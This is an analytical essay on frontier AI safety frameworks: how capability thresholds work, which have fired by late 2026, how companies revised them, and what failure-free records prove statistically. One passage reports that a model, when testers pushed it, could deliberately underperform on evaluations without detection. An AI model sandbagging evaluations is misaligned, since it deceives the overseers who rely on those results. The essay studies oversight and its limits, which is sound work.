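# Judging AI safety frameworks whose triggers have never fired

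## How trigger-based safety frameworks work and which triggers have fired

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that develops large AI models lists the abilities it considers dangerous and commits to stronger protections, or to a halt, if one of its models turns out to have them. Typical examples are helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*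 (2025).

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. OpenAI first published its own framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the abilities listed there. It wanted a plan ready for when they did, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Much of the appeal of this approach is that a company can keep building and put off the expensive safeguards until a model needs them. The drawback is that a company may go years without having to keep the most important promises in its framework.

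### From threshold to response

The basic design is an if-then rule with four steps: a capability threshold, an evaluation, a decision and a response. For example, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of developing them. In the footnotes, the imagined user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team do work that, in a world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must have the potential to do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical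 training make weapons that already exist.

Evaluations test what a model can do. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams do a research task with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the technical document a developer publishes alongside a model. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

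At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then have the final word on whether the results cross a threshold, and they report the risk assessment to the board. They have no set score to apply, because Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle the question. The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who analyzes these documents at length and often disagrees with them, agreed with that conclusion but complained that outsiders do not know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

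If Anthropic had decided the other way, the threshold would have fired, and the company would have had to declare it reached and put the planned response in place. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as the ones it already runs against known weapons, which it calls ASL-3, extended to a wider range of uses. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers (filters that screen conversations for dangerous content), controlled exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and extra security controls. Anthropic also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, strong enough to hold off well-funded attackers, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. The first version of the policy was stricter, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, because the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could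 not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

A threshold can also fire without proof that a model has reached it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra and suspended internal work that did not meet the new rules. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot show that the model is below the threshold. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released model stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

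### Four conditions

This chain protects people only if four conditions all hold. The threshold must sit below the point at which models become dangerous, evaluators must notice when a model crosses it, the company must declare the crossing or act as though it had, and the response must work. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

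If a threshold has never fired, the response it would trigger is untested, though parts of that response may already have been used. Anthropic already uses the protections it would extend to a CB-2 model to guard against known weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company document of the same name, says the classifiers had an eleven-month gap that the company failed to notice. This evidence is useful and unflattering, but it concerns novices, and nobody has seen the same protections face a funded team of PhDs who want a new weapon.

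The willingness to declare a crossing is just as untested. Lower thresholds provide less evidence here, because declaring that a model has crossed the highest ones would burden the company most, and the people who decide work for that company. From outside, a company that has never had a crossing to declare looks the same as one that had a crossing and kept quiet. Anthropic's rules on outside review make this worse in one respect. The company must obtain a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that the company itself has concluded is over its automated-research threshold. If it wrongly withholds that declaration, it also avoids the compulsory review that might have exposed the mistake. Outside scrutiny is still possible without a declaration, since a trust that oversees Anthropic can request a review, and the company gave METR access to its August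 2026 report before it had declared any such crossing.

Developers use the detection part of their frameworks when they run evaluations on each major release. But if they have judged every model so far to be below a threshold, the record provides evidence about false alarms and hardly any about misses. Measuring how often a test misses requires models known to be over the threshold, and there are none for a threshold that has never fired. Outsiders can therefore only inspect the developer's reasoning. METR (2026) did so for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think that the section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. METR gave little weight to a survey of how staff used the model, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things. According to the blog commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning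 that models scored so near the top that the tests could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.

A quiet record is least informative about the placement of the threshold. Serious harm from a model below the threshold would show that the company had set it too high, and a model well above it that proved harmless even without safeguards would suggest that it was too low. If neither happens, the company can judge placement only by its threat models, which are its accounts of how someone might get from a given ability to a catastrophe. The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI measures its lower biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures its equivalent against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops a developer from comparing each model only with its predecessor, which would let ability rise a long way without any single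 step looking large.

When a threshold has never fired, it is untested whether the developer would declare that it had been crossed and carry out the planned response. Tests for it have only produced negative results, and the fact that it hasn't fired gives almost no information about whether it is set at the right level.

### Why a threshold might not have fired

The most reassuring explanation for a trigger not firing is that no model is capable enough yet, and for CB-2 it is also the best supported. The low feasibility scores are evidence for it, and a frequent critic agrees. But Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the scores have been rising, and Mowshowitz doubts that the current method would identify in advance the model that crosses the threshold. Still, Mythos 5.1 fell far short on the hardest part of the task, as one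 would expect if it were below the threshold.

A developer could also miss a crossing by judging that a model is below a threshold it has actually passed. The best candidate so far involves Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which fires if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also fires if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Doubling is a demanding standard as Anthropic defines it. If a normal year multiplies effective scale (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

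In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took no part in the review and had not seen the unredacted version, discussed its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She read them as showing that the threshold had been crossed: progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and AI automation probably explained most of the continuing speed.

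Readers outside the company cannot settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The episode does show that a developer and an outside reviewer with deep access can look at the same models and disagree about whether a threshold has fired.

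A model could also cross a threshold unnoticed by concealing its ability. OpenAI reports that when its testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. This is evidence that evaluations could miss a crossing. It isn't evidence that they have, since the testers induced the behaviour and OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor.

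A threshold may also go untriggered because the developer changed it. The contents pages of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list updates since the previous report to both the automated-research and novel-weapons thresholds. An update can be an honest clarification, but suspicion is natural, and only comparing the old and new wording can show whether a threshold became easier or harder to cross. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it on a technicality and seems harmless. He also expects a developer to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model is plainly dangerous but falls just short on paper. If he is right, the company's judgement matters more than the written threshold in both cases.

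Thresholds can also move for innocent reasons. The EU Code requires signatories to include, for each systemic risk they identify, at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define a new one above it. A company that follows the Code will therefore always have some threshold that has not fired, whatever its models can do.

Finally, a framework may have no threshold for a particular danger. Anthropic's scaling policy has none for cyberattacks, a risk the company assesses under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from public release. It did so because of the model's hacking ability, and the scaling policy did not require it, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party digest of the model's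 system card. A count of that policy's fired thresholds would therefore not include this case. Coverage also differs between companies. In December 2025 Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not automated AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all covered.

These explanations can all be true at once. A company can correctly judge that its models are below one threshold, notice late that they have crossed another, and have no threshold for the ability that causes the damage.

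### Which thresholds have fired

Some of the highest thresholds have never fired, and some frameworks may never have had any threshold fire. But several lower thresholds have fired since 2025, and two of the most serious, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and Anthropic's threshold for automated research, fired in the autumn of 2026.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. The policy allows for this because its definition covers progress that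 Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes.

In the table, "not established" means that it is unclear whether the trigger has ever fired. METR's comparison of the frameworks covers how Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI defined their thresholds as of December 2025, but it does not track which thresholds have fired.

| Developer | Threshold | Fired by December 2026? | When, and on what basis |
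|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Yes | Precaution in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4; a finding by September 2026, for Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | No | Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below it in November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Not established | Anthropic reports a level of risk instead, "low" in August 2026 |
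| Anthropic | Automated research | Yes | Determination of 10 November 2026, resting on expected future models |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Yes | Precaution in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Not established | – |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Yes | Before August 2026; OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at this level |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Yes | Precaution on 7 August 2026; finding on 3 September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra |
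| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High and Critical | Not established | – |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | Not established | – |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Not established | – |
| Microsoft | Weapons; cyber operations; advanced autonomy | Not established | – |
| Amazon | Weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Not established | – |
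| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Not established | – |

In the two cases where the record shows both precaution and a later judgment that the capability was present, the companies began applying safeguards while they were still unsure. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and by September it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. OpenAI moved from precaution to such a judgment with Astra in under a month. Acting before being sure is what one would hope for from a developer worried about missed crossings.

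Whether the other five would do the same depends partly on how their rules are worded. Amazon will apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that excludes a model that Amazon merely cannot show to be below the threshold, which was OpenAI's situation on 7 August. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified, so a model that offers no more help than existing tools might never reach them, however capable it was. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to rate models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and defends this as flexibility while the science is young, but it means outsiders can seldom say that a rating is wrong. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks, which would make a crossing easier to verify, but its framework describes thresholds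 and procedures that the company "may utilize", so a threshold could go unfired simply because xAI chose not to use it.

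## What would show a framework to be wrong

A framework whose triggers have never fired can still be shown to be wrong if some observation would count against it. Philosophers of science have long studied a version of this problem, which is how much credit a scientific theory deserves for not having failed yet.

### Falsifiability and severe tests

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. He later illustrated it by contrasting Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers who photographed an eclipse in 1919 could have found a different amount. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority.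 His theory could account for both a man who drowns a child and a man who risks his life to save one, since each needed to prove to himself that he had the nerve to do it. Popper objected that neither case supports the theory, because it fits both.

People can test a falsifiable claim in ways it was bound to survive, so Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks for a severe test, one that the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) she imagines weighing herself on several scales before and after a trip. She checks the scales by stepping on them with three one-pound books, and they all register the extra three pounds. If these scales showed no gain after the trip, she could believe them. A scale stuck on one number would show no gain even if she had gained weight. An evaluation that finds no dangerous ability in a model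 has the same weakness unless someone has checked that it would find the ability if the model had it.

### The trouble with "acceptable risk"

GovAI describes the safeguards in Anthropic's older policy as those required "to keep risk at an acceptable level". Hardly any observation short of a disaster could contradict that claim. A year without catastrophe could reflect a sound framework or good luck, and how far it should shift anyone's belief depends on how much more likely such a year is under a sound framework than under an inadequate one. Even a catastrophe would not strictly refute the claim, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

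It is also hard to show that a company has exceeded a level of risk it never stated. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five frameworks, the latest from early 2025, and found none that stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating it. The paper contrasts this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimated odds of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves.

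Since February 2026, Anthropic's overall claim has become even harder to refute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now asks whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it may rest part of the case on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add if other developers release theirs anyway. To refute an argument from marginal risk, a critic would have to know what would have happened without Anthropic. The company does promise to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk. Under the current version, its board and the trust that oversees it must also approve any risk report in which the marginal argument plays a major role.

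### Claims that could fail early

The solution is to break the overall claim into smaller claims that could be shown false well before a disaster. The four below roughly match the conditions under which a framework protects anyone.

- *Evaluators find abilities that a model certainly has.* To test this, a developer gives evaluators a model with a dangerous ability it has already confirmed, without telling them. If they report the ability absent, they have refuted the claim. So have ordinary users who get a released model to do something its testers had said it could not. As Collman and colleagues point out, an evaluation shows the least a model can do, and companies often read it as the most. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the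 best answer. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but a negative result from such a test is closer to the stuck scale than to the calibrated one.

- *Safeguards are ready before anyone needs them.* This fails if a model reaches a threshold, or the developer can no longer rule that out, while the planned protections are not yet running. Dated forecasts make it easier to check. The EU Code of Practice asks developers to estimate when they might build models beyond their highest risk tier, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and anyone can later compare the estimate with the date on which the safeguards began to work. Anthropic has one clear failure here, the eleven-month gap in its filters against biological weapons. The gap affected contractors' conversations and dated from the filters' introduction,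 and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treats it as the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report. A company can also redefine readiness. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) than through theft by an employee.

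- *Unfavourable results change decisions.* A company refutes this when it gets a result that it had named beforehand as grounds for delay and carries on as planned. If it named nothing beforehand, almost any conduct will look like a response. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and said it had no plan to release a stronger internal model called Model 2, but it did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The decision about Model 2 may have been a response to danger. Mowshowitz notes that it might equally reflect a model specialized for internal work, so the company earns little credit for it under this heading. He also complains that the August report several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions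 as they were.

- *No serious danger appears outside the listed thresholds.* One ability that the developer itself treats as dangerous, and that none of its thresholds cover, is enough to refute this. For Anthropic's scaling policy that has already happened, because the company held back Mythos Preview over a hacking ability the policy does not address. Mowshowitz sees another gap in how the August report defines misalignment, which covers deliberate harm and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks most of the damage in a recent series of failures at OpenAI, which led up to a hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, was incidental. Collman and colleagues give an earlier example. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because nobody yet understood it well enough, while promising a compelling case that no threat it had failed to evaluate posed substantial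 risk.

The harder people have tried to make a framework fail these tests, the more strongly passing them supports it. The first test requires deliberate experiments, and the third requires companies to write down their intended decisions before the results arrive. Outsiders can apply the second and fourth mostly from public records with known dates, and Anthropic's record already contains failures on those two.

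### How a revision can protect a threshold

Suppose a company promises tighter security once a model scores 50 on some test, then raises the threshold to 70 when its best model reaches 45. It has broken no promise, but nobody will ever learn whether it would have acted at 50. Popper saw the same problem in science, where a theorist can rescue almost any theory by redefining a term or adding an assumption. He accepted such changes only if they left the theory at least as open to refutation as before.

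Anthropic changed the wording of two important thresholds during 2026. The table summarizes each version, from the February policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons wording dates from version 3.3 in May.

| Threshold | In effect from | What triggers it | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 24 February | A model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
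| | 2 April | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI help, plausibly because of automation, and could accelerate further | Readers had found the February wording unclear |
| | 8 July | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must be likely | A steady or slowing pace should not count |
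| Novel chemical and biological weapons | 24 February | A model significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with experts to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Part of a complete rewrite |
| | 26 May | A model can stand in for scarce world-class specialists, so that a well-resourced team could make a weapon comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "to better track the threat model of concern" |

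The July change made the automated-research threshold harder to reach. Every situation that meets the July wording also meets April's, but some meet only April's. For example, AI tools might keep progress steady when it would otherwise have dropped to half its old speed because other sources of improvement were running out. That could meet the April threshold, because progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it would not meet the July threshold, because progress would be no faster than it used to be.

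Anthropic had this kind of case in mind. In the changelog, it argues that if AI help is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the trend should continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is a reasonable way to define runaway progress but a weaker reason to postpone the safeguards, which include logging and analyzing all critical AI development inside the company. In the imagined case, AI would already account for half of the company's progress, and people might want those logs even if progress weren't accelerating.

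The April revision is harder to classify. The February wording could have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading and kept a more demanding one, since doubling research inputs does not necessarily double output. But it also added a separate way to meet the threshold, which is the replacement of its research staff. Anthropic said on its website that the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

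The February change looks most like the imaginary move from 45 to 70. Until then, Anthropic had a lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy had no threshold at that level, although Anthropic said it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones. In the company's favour, it kept much of the response attached to the old threshold, which would have required it to explain the risks of misaligned models and how it was reducing them. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold to fire, and it kept a similar duty under a new heading about AI sabotage.

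The May revision made the threshold for novel weapons easier to cross in some cases and harder in others. A model that let an ordinary team of PhDs build a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 without a world-class specialist would cross only the new threshold. A model that greatly sped up a team that already had its specialist and was working on something far worse than COVID-19 would cross the old threshold but perhaps not the new one. Mowshowitz accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. His worry is fair, since a model might also help such a team by saving it time or catching its mistakes.

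Anthropic also moved the burden of proof. Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force until February 2026, Anthropic could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt was a reason for stronger protection. The automated-research threshold now applies if the company determines that its models have met the definition, and doubt alone no longer triggers it.

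### The dispute over moving thresholds

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, praised the February policy's emphasis on transparent risk reports and publicly verifiable goals. But in an interview with TIME, cited in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he warned that a more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect. A fixed threshold guards against such gradual escalation by making one of the small steps conspicuous.

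Collman and colleagues wrote before the 2026 changes, but their argument is relevant to them. They think companies are overconfident about having listed the important dangers and about their ability to detect them. If so, a developer that raises a threshold because a model near it seems harmless is relying on the judgement that the threshold was supposed to check. They also noticed that a later version of Anthropic's policy left out the first version's promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

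In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists among the policy's failures that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". By August he said he took such documents seriously but no longer literally.

The defence of loosening a threshold is that the early ones were guesses. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not call for those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing. Keeping a threshold that a company believes is wrong diverts effort from better-understood dangers and gives staff a reason to think the rules are for show. Mowshowitz partly agrees, arguing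 that a company that can never loosen its rules will never dare to write strict ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company always had the right to revise the policy. It had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Both can be right, since Karnofsky is describing the text and the commenter is describing what employees said about it. The text matters more for testing the framework, and because it allows revisions, revising the policy does not contradict it.

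Competition is another argument for flexibility. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may justify doing less when a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold was in the wrong place. A company that relies on this argument should change the response and keep the threshold, so that the public still learns when a model has crossed it.

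### Telling correction from evasion

Even the critics accept some revisions, so the useful disagreement is about what a company should do when it decides that a threshold is badly drawn and a model is already close to it. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour the old threshold even then, and to accept some real disadvantages from doing so, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons why their case is different. One rule based on this idea would let a company loosen a threshold only for models it has not yet begun to test. Anthropic's July change took effect one week before the cut-off date of its August risk report. The public does not know which results the company had seen by then, so the date alone proves nothing. Such dates would be far more informative if companies published when they began testing each model.

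It also matters who approves the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions and also make the final judgement on risk and deployment. The board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body set up to oversee the company. The trust can already veto Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. Giving it a veto over any loosening of a threshold would leave the people who want to ship the model with less control over the decision.

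The wording alone often shows whether a change loosens or tightens a framework. July's change was a loosening, in the sense that fewer situations now trigger the safeguards. Anthropic still later stated, in its November stock-market filing, that it had met the narrower threshold. Over many revisions, honest corrections should sometimes make thresholds easier to reach. Anthropic's longer record is mixed. In October 2024 it demoted the self-copying threshold but added one for AI research, and in March 2025 it added another for help to state weapons programmes. But after completing one round of evaluations three days late, it extended the permitted interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the testing worse. A run of changes in one direction would still not prove bad faith, since a cautious company may have set all of its first thresholds too low.

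Under Popper's rule, a revised threshold should also make it easier for outsiders to show that a model has crossed it. The May weapons threshold does fairly well on this test because Anthropic specified the kind of team, the rarity of the expert and a baseline of 2023 models. July's wording improves on April's by adding a comparison with a pace of progress that the company recorded. April's relied entirely on a comparison with how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. July's wording keeps that comparison too, and someone still has to judge whether further acceleration is likely.

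The easiest safeguard against evasion would be for the company to apply both the old and new wordings of the threshold to the first few models it assesses after a change, and publish both results. If the results agree, the revision has made no practical difference yet. If a model crosses only the old threshold, readers will know that the company avoided a declaration by rewriting it, and can judge its reasons accordingly.

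## What a record without failures proves, in numbers

Even if a company never moved a threshold, years without an incident would prove little by themselves. Engineers and statisticians can calculate how little, because people in aviation, nuclear power and medicine often have to judge a system from a record without failures. They count demands, which are occasions when a safeguard or procedure has to work. If no threshold fires in a year, there are no demands on the planned response that year, so a long clean record may provide no more evidence than a short one.

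### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

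To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a company would therefore need about 3,000 demands without a failure. The approximation is poor for small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Demands, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AI developers are at the top of this table. By December 2026, five thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI were known to have fired. Even if all five responses had worked perfectly and we pooled the two companies' records, a failure rate of 45% would still be plausible. The responses did not all work perfectly, since Anthropic's filters against known weapons had their eleven-month gap. For a threshold that has never fired, n is zero, so we know no more about the response's reliability than we did on the day the company wrote it down.

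The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, a bound of 100% is not evidence that a response will fail.

Some parts of a response are used far more often than the response as a whole. For example, a filter screens every conversation, and testers can try thousands of attacks on it in a week. But 3,000 blocked attacks show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if future attackers choose their methods much as the testers did, and real attackers look for a method that works and then keep using it.

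Somebody also has to notice a failure for it to enter the record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect, a reviewer should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Counting the months of Anthropic's gap as successes would have included conversations that the filters never screened.

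### Ten evaluations that find nothing

Evaluators assess every major model, while the planned response is used only if a threshold is crossed. If evaluators have never reported a crossing, a simple example shows that this record may count slightly against them, even though it can look like a long series of successes.

Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of crossing a threshold. A good evaluator catches 90% of crossings, a poor one catches 30%, and neither raises false alarms. Outsiders don't know which kind the company has, so they start with even odds.

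A good evaluator stays silent when a model has not crossed the threshold (90% of the time) and when it misses a crossing (10% of the remaining 10%, or 1%), so the probability of silence is 0.91. A poor evaluator misses 70% of crossings, which raises the probability to 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97. Silence is therefore slightly more likely from a poor evaluator, and by Bayes' rule each silent result multiplies the odds that the evaluator is good by 0.91/0.97, or about 0.94. After ten independent silent results, those odds have fallen from even (1) to about 0.53, a probability of 35%.

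A single declared crossing would be much more informative. It has a 9% chance under the good evaluator and a 3% chance under the poor one, so it would triple the odds that the evaluator is good. If it came after the ten results without one, it would raise the probability from 35% to 61%.

The ten silent results provide some reassurance about the models. The chance that at least one of the ten models had crossed the threshold was 65% before the evaluations and is 38% after them. But that 38% is a weighted average of about 10% if the evaluator is good and 53% if the evaluator is poor. Finding out which figure applies requires other evidence about the evaluator.

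The example depends on the assumption about false alarms. If the poor evaluator also wrongly flagged more than about 7% of harmless models, silence would start to be evidence for the good one. False alarms can happen in practice, because a company may act as a precaution and later find that the model was below the threshold. At the highest thresholds, though, a false alarm would be very expensive, so a company has a strong reason to avoid one.

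A defender of the company might add that no catastrophe followed any of the ten releases. To include this, suppose a missed crossing leads to visible harm with probability h. The chance that the trigger doesn't fire and no harm is seen is then 0.90 + 0.01 × (1 − h) for the good evaluator and 0.90 + 0.07 × (1 − h) for the poor one.

| Chance that a missed crossing causes visible harm | Probability that the evaluator is good, after ten silent and harmless models |
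|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% |

At best, the absence of harm brings outsiders back to the even odds they started with. If every missed crossing caused visible harm, a record with no fired triggers and no harm would mean that none of the ten models had crossed, and the two evaluators behave identically on such models. The true value of h is probably nearer the top of the table, because a model that could help build a weapon does no harm until someone with the motive and the means uses it, which may take years.

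Giving each evaluator a single detection rate is also a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of these evaluations in which the detection rate depends on the level of danger testers are looking for. An evaluator's success in catching a crossing at a lower threshold may therefore be little evidence that they would catch one at a higher threshold.

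### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers had this argument in the early 1990s, when manufacturers were giving computers more control of aircraft. The usual requirement for a civil airliner was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even a single critical system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

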